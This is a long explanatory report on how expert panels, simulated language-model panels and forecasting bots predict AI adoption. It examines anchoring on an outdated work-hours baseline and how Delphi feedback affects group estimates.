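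Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts too. They expected less progress in 26% of the forecasts and more in 4%, and the rest showed no significant difference. Some of the gaps were large. The median expert expected autonomous vehicles to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%. But superforecasters expected drugs discovered with AI to make up 45% of sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, compared with the experts' 25%.

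The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts and more in 21%. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the difference. Among the 832 members of the public who had accuracy scores from an earlier project, the more accurate half did not consistently expect more or less progress than the other half.

The heads of AI companies expected much faster change than the panel did. In January 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything. That May, he said AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In August, Elon Musk endorsed a post predicting that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030. The panel's median forecast was that the number of white-collar jobs in the US would grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued.

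The panel is only partly free of the financial incentives that may influence executives, although Murphy and colleagues count this freedom as an advantage. Seventy-six of the panelists work in the AI industry, and some of them presumably own shares in it. Executives also see unreleased models, which most panelists don't. In an earlier tournament by the Institute, both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress, so the difference between the panel's forecasts and the executives' is not evidence that the executives are wrong.

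### Experts on housework in the UK and Japan

A panel can be divided by traits other than profession. *The future(s) of unpaid work* (Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues, 2023) examined whether experts' country and gender affect their estimates. It responded to a 2013 forecast by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne that put 47% of US employment at high risk of automation. That figure rests on the judgment of a group of machine learning researchers, who labeled 70 occupations as automatable or not. An algorithm then extended the labels to 632 others. Many later studies reused the labels, along with any errors the group had made.

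Lehdonvirta and colleagues recruited 65 AI experts from universities, corporate research and business, with similar numbers of women and men. In the first round of their Delphi study, which began in 2020, they interviewed ten of the experts to settle the questions. In the second round, all the experts estimated how much of the time spent on each of 17 household tasks could be automated within five and ten years. Those with the highest and lowest estimates explained them in writing. In the third round, everyone saw the group's results and the explanations, and could revise their estimates.

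On average, the experts thought that 39% of the time spent on a task could be automated within ten years. The estimates ranged from 21% for physical childcare to 59% for grocery shopping. The averages by country and gender were:

| | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 38.0% | 37.5% |
| Men | 45.6% | 35.3% |

Women in the two countries gave almost the same answer, so the men account for nearly all of the difference between the countries. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that many Japanese men in expert positions have little experience of housework. In a 2016 survey, only 52% of Japanese men aged 20 to 59 reported doing any, compared with 88% of men in a similar British survey. Some of the Japanese men on the panel argued that there was little demand for household automation at its likely price. One of the Japanese women pointed out that people already pay a lot for good vacuum cleaners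 and rice cookers.

The instructions told the experts to consider only technical feasibility, but many also considered cost and social acceptance, so their own lives could influence their estimates. A panel's composition may therefore matter more for questions about adoption, where these factors are relevant, than for questions about a benchmark score.

This explanation is tentative. Each cell of the table represents about 16 people who were not a random sample, and individual experts' averages ranged from 9% to 72%. If one person in a group of 16 had said 72% instead of 40%, the group's average would have risen by two points. Age or specialty could also explain some of the differences.

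Even if the gender difference in the UK is real, it would not distort most panels much. On the British figures, a panel with 78% men, like the one Murphy and colleagues recruited, would average 43.9%, and one with equal numbers of men and women would average 41.8%. A ten-point gap between men in two countries matters more to an organizer who recruits everyone from one country. The Delphi feedback does not solve this problem, since the table shows the estimates after revision, when 57 of the 65 experts had changed at least one answer.

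### Language models as panelists

Recruiting experts is slow and expensive, so researchers have tried filling the seats with language models. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, simulate an entire panel:

1. The analyst defines the quantity and assembles the evidence.
2. The analyst sets up five panelists, all running on the same language model, and gives each a persona, such as a malware specialist or a compliance officer.
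3. Each panelist produces an estimate, a plausible range and written reasons, without access to the others' answers.
4. The language model, in the role of facilitator, summarizes the estimates and the arguments for higher and lower values, without attributing them to anyone.
5. The panelists revise their estimates, and the analyst takes the mean or median.

A human Delphi with three rounds typically takes three to four months. A simulated one is cheap enough to repeat whenever the evidence changes.

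Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panelists on questions with known answers. They took three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one AI system's success rate, and asked for an estimate based on the other systems' results. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both since replaced by newer models, the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other systems gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the systems and benchmarks, the estimates lost most of their accuracy, so the panelists had been using knowledge about the systems. This test used only one round of answers, so it doesn't show whether the exchange between panelists helps. The panelists were also overconfident about their ranges, which contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

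Lorenz and Fritz repeated three expert-panel studies with language models in place of the human experts. In one of the original studies, two human panels estimated how much a language model would help someone develop malware, and their estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. The GPT-5.1 panel differed from one of them by 5 points, and the Claude panel by 12.8.

The results were worse for distant dates. In a study of how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level, the human median for 2050 under strong warming was 120 millimeters, while both simulated panels gave about 65. For 2300, the simulated panels differed from each other by a factor of 2.6. Nobody knows the right answers yet, so the human figures are only a point of comparison.

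*The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (Speed and Metwally, 2025) adds an AI respondent to a panel of human experts. A human facilitator chooses the literature that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro may use. Gemini and six senior experts each rate the statements on a questionnaire and give reasons. The facilitator compares the reasons as well as the ratings, because two experts who give different ratings may agree once they say which patients or situations they have in mind. The facilitator judges the panel large enough if the last experts to answer add no new arguments.

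Speed and Metwally tested the method in three phases. In the first, Gemini reproduced 95% of the conclusions of six published expert statements on subjects such as concussion and back pain. Gemini was allowed to use only evidence from before each statement, but its training data may have contained some of the answers. In the second phase, Gemini and six newly recruited clinicians rated 20 statements about insomnia and agreed on the direction of 95% of them. Gemini's reasons showed less practical experience than the clinicians' did. The third phase applied the method to 143 questions about endurance training and 159 about strength training, and the experts reached some form of consensus on more than 90% of them.

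These subjects all have a large literature, and the task was to judge what is good practice now. A high rate of agreement on them shows that a language model can summarize what experts have written, but experts have written much less about assisted work hours in 2030.

### How well AI systems forecast

Forecasting tournaments provide a more direct test, because forecasts can be checked against what happened. In Metaculus' spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast 297 questions about events between January and May. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 1.25 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points.

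The comparison overstates AI's skill in one respect, because Metaculus selected the best bots from a large field. A planner who asks an ordinary chatbot should expect less accurate forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a summary of eleven analyses, reports that one of Metaculus' own bots came 33rd of 1,130 in the site's Spring 2026 Cup. It also came 33rd among the 54 forecasters who had answered most of the questions, which put it in the bottom half of that group. Specialized systems do better. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that an AI from the company Preseen finished third in a recent Cup, behind two humans.

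In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion from a benchmark the Institute runs. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disagreed in *Not So Fast*, arguing that many of the questions are unlike those decision-makers ask and that AI systems may be copying prediction market prices. The company has an obvious interest in the matter, but its point about copying has independent support. On some of the questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested, including the superforecasters' median, had clearly beaten that price. On those questions, a system that just repeats the price would do about as well as the best forecasters, human or AI.

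### Do simulated experts make independent errors?

Adding panelists helps much less when their errors are correlated. Suppose each panelist's estimate is typically off by 10 points. If the errors are independent, the average of five panelists is typically off by 4.5 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is typically off by 9.2 points, and increasing the panel to 500 only reduces that to 8.9.

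Using different personas on the same model seems to provide little independence. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated a study on ransomware, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per question in the first round, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After feedback, the gap was 0.5 points between personas and 4.4 between models. Panelists who agree closely may all be right, but extra personas add little information, and a simulated panel's narrow spread is not a reason to trust its estimates.

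Using several models helps, though they can make the same mistake. One ransomware question concerned the size of the ransom when a victim pays. The briefing gave a 30% chance of payment and an average payment of $550,000. In both the GPT-5.1 and the Claude panel, four of the five panelists multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000 instead of $550,000. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake by reading the panelists' reasons, and it disappeared when they stated the question more clearly. This suggests that an organizer can run a simulated panel before inviting any humans, to find out how people might misread the questions.

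Human experts who read the same background material are not fully independent either, but they at least come to it from different jobs and experiences, as the housework study shows.

### From short-range questions to 2030

The Metaculus results concern events a few months away, but a planner needs a figure for 2030. Over a few months, a forecaster can do well by following the news and assuming most things will stay as they are. Over several years, the share of assisted hours depends on whether firms reorganize their work and how often AI takes over whole tasks. No AI system has a record on adoption questions that far ahead, and most human experts don't either.

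A simulated panel with internet access may also find the published 18% and repeat it, giving the planner two matching numbers from one source. The planner can avoid this by turning off search and using models whose training data ends before November 2025, when the original panel's forecasts came out, but the simulated panel would then miss all the evidence since.

The St. Louis survey allows a modest test of a simulated panel. A planner could ask the panel to predict the survey's next few quarterly figures, then compare its errors with those of a straight line fitted to the earlier figures. If the panel isn't more accurate than the line over a year, there is little reason to prefer its forecasts for 2030.

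## Anchoring on the first number shown

The experts who forecast AI-assisted work hours saw an outdated baseline of 2.0% next to the question; the corrected figure is 4.1%. To judge how the error affected their 18% forecast for 2030, a planner needs to know how strongly such an anchor affects estimates.

### The wheel of fortune

In the best-known demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had an experimenter spin a wheel of fortune in front of each participant. The participant first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. Although the wheel obviously had nothing to do with the question, the median estimate was 25% among people who had seen a 10 and 45% among people who had seen a 65 (Block and Harper, 1991, *Overconfidence in Estimation*).

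The anchoring index expresses the size of the effect. It is the difference between the two groups' median estimates, divided by the difference between their anchors:

(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55 ≈ 0.36

At an index of 0 the anchor makes no difference, and at 1 the estimates move as far as the anchors do. To choose the anchors, Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, collected unaided estimates from a separate calibration group. They set the low anchor at the 15th percentile of those estimates and the high anchor at the 85th, so that some people would have given similar answers without seeing an anchor.

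Psychologists have proposed two main causes. One is that people start from the anchor, adjust in the direction that seems right, and stop too early, at the first value they find plausible. They may stop at 45 when adjusting down from 65, but at 25 when adjusting up from 10. The other is selective recall. To decide whether the share is above 65%, a person briefly imagines that it is and thinks of facts that would fit, which are still in mind when they make an estimate. A panelist who reads that AI assists 2% of work hours may think of plumbers and bartenders, while one who reads 6.6% may think of the AI features in office software.

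Anchoring is easy to reproduce, and the textbook chapter *Anchoring effect* advises teachers that 20 participants are enough for a classroom demonstration. It also affects experts. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* describes a field experiment in which professional real estate agents and students estimated the right list price for a property after seeing a high or a low anchor. The agents' anchoring index was 67%, so two groups of agents who see anchors $60,000 apart will give estimates about $40,000 apart. Some of this may be reasonable, since an existing price can be a clue to a house's value. But nobody has as much practice forecasting AI adoption as agents have pricing houses.

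According to *How and Why Different Forms of Expertise Moderate Anchor Precision*, more precise prices anchor amateurs more strongly, but a very precise price, such as €978,781.63 for a house, can backfire with experts. That research is about bargaining, so it only hints at how panelists might respond to a baseline of "2.0%".

### A baseline that doubled

Unlike a number on a wheel, a baseline is something panelists are supposed to use, so a wrong one will mislead even a panelist with no psychological bias. The 2.0% was the midpoint of the first estimate by Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, based on an August 2024 survey. They then revised the paper several times.

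| Version | Share of work hours assisted | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 0.5–3.5% | 2.0% |
| February 2025 | 1.3–5.4% | 3.35% |
| October 2025 | 1.6–6.6% | 4.1% |

All three versions describe the second half of 2024, so the doubling doesn't mean that AI use doubled. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025) describes usage rates as fairly stable between August and November 2024. According to a later note on the post, the researchers revised their 2024 results because they had changed the order of the survey questions. The October revision of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, whose abstract rounds the range to 1–7%, came out two weeks before the Forecasting Research Institute published the panel's forecasts.

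The panelists saw a mix of figures from two versions. The background paragraph gave a range of 1.3–5.4%, and the next gave the average of that range as 2.0%, although it is 3.35%. An attentive panelist could have noticed the mismatch, but at least one took the lower number at face value. In a written rationale that Murphy and colleagues quote, this panelist contrasted "current usage (2% of work hours)" with the roughly half of all tasks that AI could speed up, and expected explosive growth.

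What the forecast would have been with the right baseline depends on how people arrived at 18%. Three routes are possible:

| How a panelist got from 2% to 18% | Same reasoning from 4.1% | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplied the current share by 9 | 9 × 4.1 | 37% |
| Added 16 percentage points | 4.1 + 16 | 20% |
| Pictured the level in 2030 directly | The baseline plays no part | 18% |

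In the last case, a panelist might expect 45% of all hours to be in jobs where AI is useful, and people in those jobs to use it for 40% of their time, which gives 18% of all hours. A planner budgeting for training would want to know which row is right, because the first implies about twice as many assisted hours as the last.

The panel's other answers are consistent with multiplication but don't establish it. The median forecasts were 4% for the end of 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030, so the series roughly doubles at each step from the 2% baseline. But somebody who pictured 18% in 2030 and drew a smooth curve back to 2% would produce much the same series.

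The panelists' ranges also leave it unclear whether they estimated by multiplying or by picturing levels. Block and Harper found that people tend to set ranges in ratios. On unfamiliar quantities, the upper limit was about twice the best guess, and the best guess was about twice the lower limit. The panel's median quantiles for 2027 were 5%, 8% and 14%, which are closer to evenly spaced in ratio (1.6 and 1.75) than in difference (3 and 6 points). For 2030 they were 9%, 18% and 28%, which are closer to evenly spaced in difference (9 and 10 points) than in ratio (2 and 1.6). Panelists may therefore have multiplied for the near future and pictured levels for the distant one. This is weak evidence, because each median can come from a different panelist and anyone who believes in a ceiling will shorten the upper end of the range.

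The baseline probably distorted the forecast for the end of 2025 the most. The median forecast of 4% was double the number the panelists had read, but slightly below the corrected figure for late 2024. Hardly anyone who knew the corrected figure would have expected a year without growth. For 2030, panelists had more reason to think about upper limits, office software and the pace of change in organizations, so the baseline may have mattered less.

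All panelists saw the same 2.0% baseline, so an anchoring index can't be calculated without a second group to compare them with. The wide spread of answers (9% to 30% for the middle half of the experts) shows that the baseline didn't determine the forecasts, but a different baseline could still have raised everyone's answer.

Murphy and colleagues disclose the error and compare the 18% with the corrected 4.1%, about a 4.4-fold rise. That is the correct gap between the forecast and the best current measurement, but it isn't the rise panelists had in mind, since they were looking at a ninefold one. A planner should therefore not write that experts expect AI-assisted hours to quadruple.

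### Old numbers in the AI Digest survey

Baselines also go out of date without anyone making a mistake. For its 2025 forecasting survey, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked readers to predict the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of the year. Annualized revenue is the current rate of income scaled up to a full year. The survey gave the current value as $4.7 billion. Epoch AI, a research organization that helped analyze the 421 responses, points out that this figure relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of about $6.4 billion.

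The median forecast was $16 billion, 3.4 times the baseline, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. With a baseline of $6.4 billion, respondents would have forecast about $22 billion if they had applied the same multiple, or $17.7 billion if they had added the same dollar amount. The old baseline can explain at most about 40% of the shortfall. The rest came from growth that few had expected. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year, while many respondents wrote that they were extrapolating growth of two to three times.

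These rationales are better evidence than anything in the work-hours data that respondents multiplied the baseline by a growth rate. They don't show that the baseline influenced respondents beyond the information it gave them, because someone who multiplies the latest known figure by an expected growth rate is doing what the organizer hoped for. A respondent who expected revenue to grow 2.5 times a year, and knew that the baseline was four months old, could easily have updated it to about $6.4 billion before starting.

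The survey's coding question is a more complicated case. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems from real projects, and the best AI score shown to the first respondents was 55%. OpenAI then announced a score of about 71% for its model o3, and the organizers updated the figure several weeks after the survey had opened. According to Epoch AI, some of the respondents with lower forecasts had reasoned from 55%. Yet the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88%, and the actual best score was about 81%. So the old figure probably lowered some individual forecasts even though the median was too high, and anyone who looked only at the median's error would have seen no sign of anchoring on the low number.

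On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o3 raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was around 30% too low before o3's announcement and around 10% too high after it. This looks like anchoring on the latest score, but the later respondents had a good reason to raise their forecasts, because they had learned that a new kind of model could make a sudden leap. The two groups also consisted of different people, who had chosen when to answer.

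The FrontierMath baseline was also defective because the 25% came from OpenAI's own testing, while the final result came from Epoch AI's, which tends to give lower scores. Epoch AI's best figure for o3 was 18.7%. Someone who expected a gain of 20 points would have forecast 45% from OpenAI's baseline and 39% from Epoch AI's. An organizer can avoid this by taking the baseline from the source that will later supply the final result.

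A baseline can become outdated while a survey is still open. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened a survey on April 20, 2026, the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% success took people 1.5 hours, by METR's measure. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of just over three hours for an Anthropic model. Most of the progress that the median expert expected for the year had already happened, and anyone who answered after May 8 may or may not have known about the new result.

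### Why not leave the baseline out?

An organizer might give no baseline for fear of misleading panelists, but they then have to guess the present before they can forecast the future, and their guesses about AI adoption could differ enormously. According to The FRED Blog, 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the previous week in the second quarter of 2026, but it assisted only 6.3% of work hours. A panelist forecasting the share of work hours who vaguely remembers "about 40%" from a news story could start more than six times too high, and the planner would receive a 2030 forecast that mostly reflected that mistake.

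The panel's dropped question about schools shows how hard it is to fill such a gap. The Institute wanted a forecast of the percentage of lesson time US pupils would spend using AI teaching tools. No official figure existed, so the question included related numbers: 75% of pupils worldwide had used AI at some point, 49% of US pupils used ChatGPT for schoolwork at least weekly, and an average school week had about 28 hours of lessons. Murphy and colleagues don't say what people misunderstood, so the missing baseline may not have caused the confusion. But 75% and 49% are shares of pupils, and a hurried reader could easily have used them as starting points for a share of lesson time.

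### Testing the remedies

One remedy is to ask each panelist to write down privately an estimate of the current share and a forecast for 2030, then show the measured share and allow a revision. Suppose a panelist writes 10% for today and 30% for 2030, and then learns that today's share is 4.1%. If the new forecast is about 12%, the panelist has kept the threefold growth. If it is 24%, the panelist has kept the increase of 20 points, and if it is still 30%, the panelist was thinking of a level. The work-hours survey lacked the information needed to distinguish these three cases.

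Experiments by Block and Harper support part of this remedy. They asked people for ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time, on subjects such as the area of Singapore. In one experiment, with 40 people per group, the ranges contained the true value only 34.5% of the time when people gave them without first making a best guess, 35% when they only kept a best guess in mind, and 43.8% when they first wrote one down. The writing therefore seems to matter, but even the group that wrote was far too confident, and its estimates were not significantly more accurate. Writing a best guess first may therefore produce more realistic ranges without moving the center of the forecast.

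When people saw a stranger's guesses, their own estimates correlated with those guesses at about 0.4 to 0.5, compared with roughly zero for people who hadn't seen them. They also rated their ability to estimate the quantities higher, at 5.1 on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.3 for people who saw no number and 3.5 for people who had written their own guess. The participants were mostly students answering general-knowledge questions, and a stranger's guess is less informative than an official baseline. But the result suggests that a panelist's confidence after reading a number is a poor guide to the quality of the forecast. Another panelist's estimate or the group's median can also act as an anchor.

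Many organizers ask for the lowest and highest plausible values before the best guess, as in the four-step question format of the IDEA protocol. This order is meant to stop the best guess from keeping the bounds too close to it. Block and Harper's results cast some doubt on this reasoning, because people who wrote a best guess first gave wider ranges than people who gave only a range. Block and Harper didn't test a group that gave bounds first and a best guess afterwards, so their experiments don't show which order is better. Neither order removes the influence of a baseline that is already on the page, because a panelist who believes the current share is 2% will set both bounds with that figure in mind.

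Panelists who see several reference points for the same measure are less likely to treat any one of them as the natural starting point. For work hours, the organizer could give the lower and upper bounds (1.6% and 6.6%) and the last few quarterly figures, each with its date. Adding general adoption statistics would be riskier. TechInformed, a technology news site, reports on a Federal Reserve note that compares three US figures for late 2025. About 18% of firms had adopted AI, about 41% of workers used generative AI for work, and 78% of the labor force worked at firms that had adopted AI. All three are far above the share of work hours, and averaging them with 4.1% would produce a meaningless number.

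Random assignment of baselines is the only one of these remedies that measures anchoring, though it doesn't remove it. The organizer can do this without showing anyone a false figure. One group could see "at least 1.6%" and another "at most 6.6%", both correct for late 2024, while a third saw no number, like the calibration group of Jacowitz and Kahneman. If the first two groups' medians for 2030 were 15% and 20%, the anchoring index would be 5 / 5, or 1.

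For baselines, the index can go well above 1 because people may multiply them. If one group saw 2.0% and forecast 18%, and another saw 4.1% and forecast 37%, the index would be 19 / 2.1, or about 9. Ratios are easier to interpret here. The second group's baseline and forecast are both about twice the first group's, which would suggest that people multiply. Forecasts of 18% and 20% would instead suggest that they add percentage points to the baseline or choose a level directly.

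A panel of ordinary size could detect the larger of these effects, a gap of 19 points, but not the smaller, a gap of two. With about 110 experts in each half, and answers as widely spread as those on the work-hours question, chance alone could easily separate the two medians by up to five points. The planner can accept this limit, since an error of two points would hardly change a training budget, while an error of 19 would double it.

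## Conformity when panelists see each other's estimates

A Delphi facilitator shows panelists the group's median estimate, which can act as an anchor. This is meant to help people who have overlooked something correct their estimates, but some may also move just because others disagree with them. The answers draw closer together in both cases, so a planner who sees only the final round can't tell why they did.

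### One round, step by step

In a Delphi, every panelist first writes down an estimate in private, and the facilitator shows none until all are in, so that nobody can follow whoever answers first. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, describes a model by the economist Abhijit Banerjee in which people choose between two options one after another, and each person sees the earlier choices. If the first person has wrong information, everyone else may follow, even though each of them reasons correctly and most would have chosen well alone.

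The facilitator then sends out a summary, and the panelists revise. A simple model treats each revision as a compromise between a panelist's own estimate and the group's:

new estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × group median

A panelist with a w of 0 ignores the group, and one with a w of 1 adopts its median. Someone who raises their estimate from 12% to 15% of work hours after seeing a median of 18% has a w of 0.5. The formula measures how far people move toward the median but doesn't explain their reasons for moving.

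Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, use a version of this model in which w depends on confidence. They asked each member of a group how many of the others would do worse on the question. In a group of ten, a member who answers "three" gives their own estimate a weight of 0.3 and the median a weight of 0.7.

### How individuals can improve while the group gets worse

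Suppose five panelists, each with a w of 0.5, estimate the share of assisted work hours in a quarter before the survey results are out. The survey later puts the share at 5.7%. These numbers are invented.

| | First estimate | Distance from 5.7% | Revised estimate | Distance from 5.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panelist A | 2% | 3.7 | 3% | 2.7 |
| Panelist B | 3% | 2.7 | 3.5% | 2.2 |
| Panelist C | 4% | 1.7 | 4% | 1.7 |
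| Panelist D | 5% | 0.7 | 4.5% | 1.2 |
| Panelist E | 11% | 5.3 | 7.5% | 1.8 |
| Mean of the estimates | 5.0% | 0.7 | 4.5% | 1.2 |
| Median of the estimates | 4% | 1.7 | 4% | 1.7 |

Three of the five panelists end up closer to the truth, and the panelists' average distance from it falls from 2.8 points to 1.9. But the group's mean moves further from the truth, and its median doesn't change.

The explanation is an identity that holds for any set of estimates:

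squared error of the group mean = average squared error of the individuals − variance of the estimates

The variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own mean. For the invented panel, the identity gives:

- before feedback: 10.49 − 10 = 0.49
- after feedback: 3.94 − 2.5 = 1.44

Feedback reduced the individuals' average squared error by 6.55, but it reduced the variance of their estimates by 7.5, so the group's squared error rose by 0.95. Panelist E had the worst estimate, but it was the only one above the truth, and it offset the four that were too low. When E moved towards the others, much of that offset disappeared.

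More rounds make this worse. If everyone again moves halfway to the median, E's estimate falls to 5.75%, and after one more round it is below 4.9%. The true value then lies outside the panel's range.

### When feedback helps

Feedback tends to help when the more accurate panelists move less, because this gives them more influence without anyone having to identify them. For example, two panelists might estimate 4% and 10% when the true value is 5%. If both move halfway to the midpoint of 7%, their estimates become 5.5% and 8.5%, and the mean stays at 7%. If the first instead moves 20% of the way and the second 80%, their estimates become 4.6% and 7.6%, and the mean falls to 6.1%, which is closer to the true value.

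People do seem to behave like this to some extent. In Gürçay's experiment, described below, the member with the best first estimate in each group changed it less than the others did on 12 of the 16 questions, and the member with the worst first estimate changed it more on all 16. Becker reports that Madirolas and de Polavieja found the same tendency in data from an earlier experiment. Their paper, *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* (2015), proposes taking these individual differences into account when estimating a group's answer. An analyst who tried this would have to watch for panelists who never change their minds about anything.

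The tendency does not guarantee a better group estimate. In the panel of five, E was the least accurate, and the mean would have been even less accurate if E had moved all the way to the median. The effect on the mean depends on whether the people who hold firm are pulling it towards the truth. That depends on where the first estimates lie around the true value, which nobody knows at the time. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 people in total. They concluded that one can't predict whether influence will help from a group's pattern of communication alone, because the effect also depends on the first estimates.

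Feedback also can't correct a mistake that most of the panel shares. One of Gürçay's questions was what percentage of Americans have a pet. The correct answer was 63%. In one set of groups, the typical member was off by 23 points before seeing the others' answers and by 25 points afterwards.

### What experiments have found

According to Gürçay and colleagues, the standard review of Delphi experiments, by Gene Rowe and George Wright (1999), found that Delphi groups mostly did better than groups of people who answered independently. Against ordinary discussion groups, they did better in five comparisons and tied in two. Becker is less impressed, because the old studies had participants exchange information in different ways and often had weak controls. Delphi panelists typically answered at least twice, while the independent groups answered once, so some of the improvement could have come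 from thinking about the question a second time.

Later experiments dealt with this by having the control group answer again too. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. The students answered each question five times and earned money for every answer within 40% of the truth, and more for closer answers. Between answers, they saw the group's average for two questions, everyone's individual estimates for another two, and nothing for the remaining two.

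Feedback made the estimates much more alike and the students more confident, but it did not significantly reduce the group's error. It also left the true value nearer the edge of the group's range. An observer had to include about one more estimate at each end to enclose the true value than in groups without feedback.

The psychologist Simon Farrell replied that the individual students had become more accurate. This follows from the identity above, because if the variance falls and the group's error stays the same, the individuals' average error must fall. *Reply to Farrell* (2011) answered that better individual estimates can occur alongside "collective tunnel vision". It also pointed out that the students had rated their confidence before they learned what they had earned, so success can't explain the rise in confidence. Both sides describe the data correctly. The feedback helps a student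 who wants a better answer, but not a planner who was going to average the answers anyway.

The Zurich experiment showed students in one condition the arithmetic mean of their group's estimates, instead of the median used in a typical Delphi, so a few huge guesses could distort the feedback. Across all groups, first estimates of the number of murders had a mean of 838 and a median of 170, and the correct number was 198. A few students entered absurdly high numbers for fun, to see how far the average would jump. Lorenz and colleagues removed those answers from their analysis, but the other students in the group had already seen the resulting average.

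Gürçay and colleagues recruited about 280 students at the University of Pennsylvania. Those in the control condition answered 16 questions twice on their own, and their second answers were no more accurate than their first on any question. The others, in groups of eight to ten, saw each other's estimates and confidence ratings and exchanged typed messages for 90 seconds before answering again. Their second answers were significantly more accurate on 12 of the questions. Paying people for the group's accuracy instead of their own made no consistent difference.

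This is good evidence that the improvement came from other people and not from students reconsidering their own estimates. However, the tests measured the errors of individuals, so they don't show whether the group's average or median improved. Gürçay's team also reanalyzed the Zurich data with the same tests and found that feedback had helped there too, which fits Farrell's point about individuals. Unlike the Zurich students, the Pennsylvania students did not become consistently more confident.

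The best evidence about the group's own estimate comes from a 2017 experiment by Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola. They recruited 1,360 people online to estimate things like the calories in a plate of food or the number of candies in a jar. Some participants formed networks of 40, in which each person saw the average estimate of the people they were connected to. A control group answered three times without seeing anyone else's estimates. In half the networks everyone had the same number of connections, and in the other half one central person had far more than anyone else.

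The group's estimate became more accurate when everyone had equal connections. In the networks with a central person, it was as likely to worsen as to improve, depending on what that person believed. Becker argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect the improvement.

The panel of five shows where part of the improvement comes from. If the facilitator shows the mean of 5% instead of the median of 4%, and everyone again moves halfway, the estimates become 3.5, 4, 4.5, 5 and 8%. The mean stays at 5%, but the median rises from 4% to 4.5%, which is closer to the truth. Showing the mean helps because most people guess too low on such questions and a few guess very high, which leaves the mean above the median. If the mean is too high, as it was for the Swiss murders, showing it could make the median less accurate. The group's mean can also improve if the more accurate people give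 more weight to their own estimates.

A Delphi in which everyone receives the same summary of all the answers is close to Becker's networks with equal connections, which is encouraging. But people's errors in guessing the number of candies in a jar are largely independent, while experts on AI adoption read many of the same reports, so feedback will probably help the experts less.

Most of the gain in accuracy may come from the first revision. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* describes an experiment in which participants in groups of six guessed a proportion three times. The typical error, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 11.9 in the first round, 10.0 in the second and 9.8 in the third. Accuracy alone is a weak reason to plan a third round, since each round takes time and some panelists drop out.

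### Learning or conformity?

Psychologists distinguish between changing an answer to fit in and changing it because other people's answers are informative. In Solomon Asch's classic demonstration of conformity, participants sometimes gave an obviously false answer after everyone else in the room had given it. In 1955, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard repeated the experiment with participants who could see each other and with anonymous ones. Becker reports that people conformed in both cases, but significantly less when they were anonymous. Anonymity is therefore worth having, but it may be incomplete. Gürçay and colleagues cite an argument by Fergus Bolger and George Wright that confidence ratings can reveal something about who is speaking.

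It can be reasonable for panelists to move towards the estimates of anonymous strangers. If 50 careful people have looked at a question and most of them disagree with me, I have some reason to think I've missed something. That reason is stronger if they reached their views independently. A panelist who forecasts 30% for 2030 and then sees a median of 18% may assume the median reflects many independent judgments, but in the work-hours survey, all the experts had read the same mistaken baseline of 2.0%. Someone who had noticed the mistake and adjusted for it would make their forecast worse by deferring to people who hadn't.

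Seeing the other panelists' reasons helps a panelist judge whether the others know anything new, which the median estimate alone doesn't show. A panelist who has already allowed for those arguments can leave their estimate unchanged.

When panelists share their reasons, the panel can also move towards an outlier. In the panel of five, suppose E explains that the survey counts AI features built into office software, which the other four had forgotten. Each of the four adds 1.5 points, and E, after reading their arguments about manual work, comes down to 9%. The estimates are now 3.5, 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 and 9%, with a mean of 5.8%. C and D have moved away from the old median, which can't happen in the simple model, where everyone either moves towards the median or stays put.

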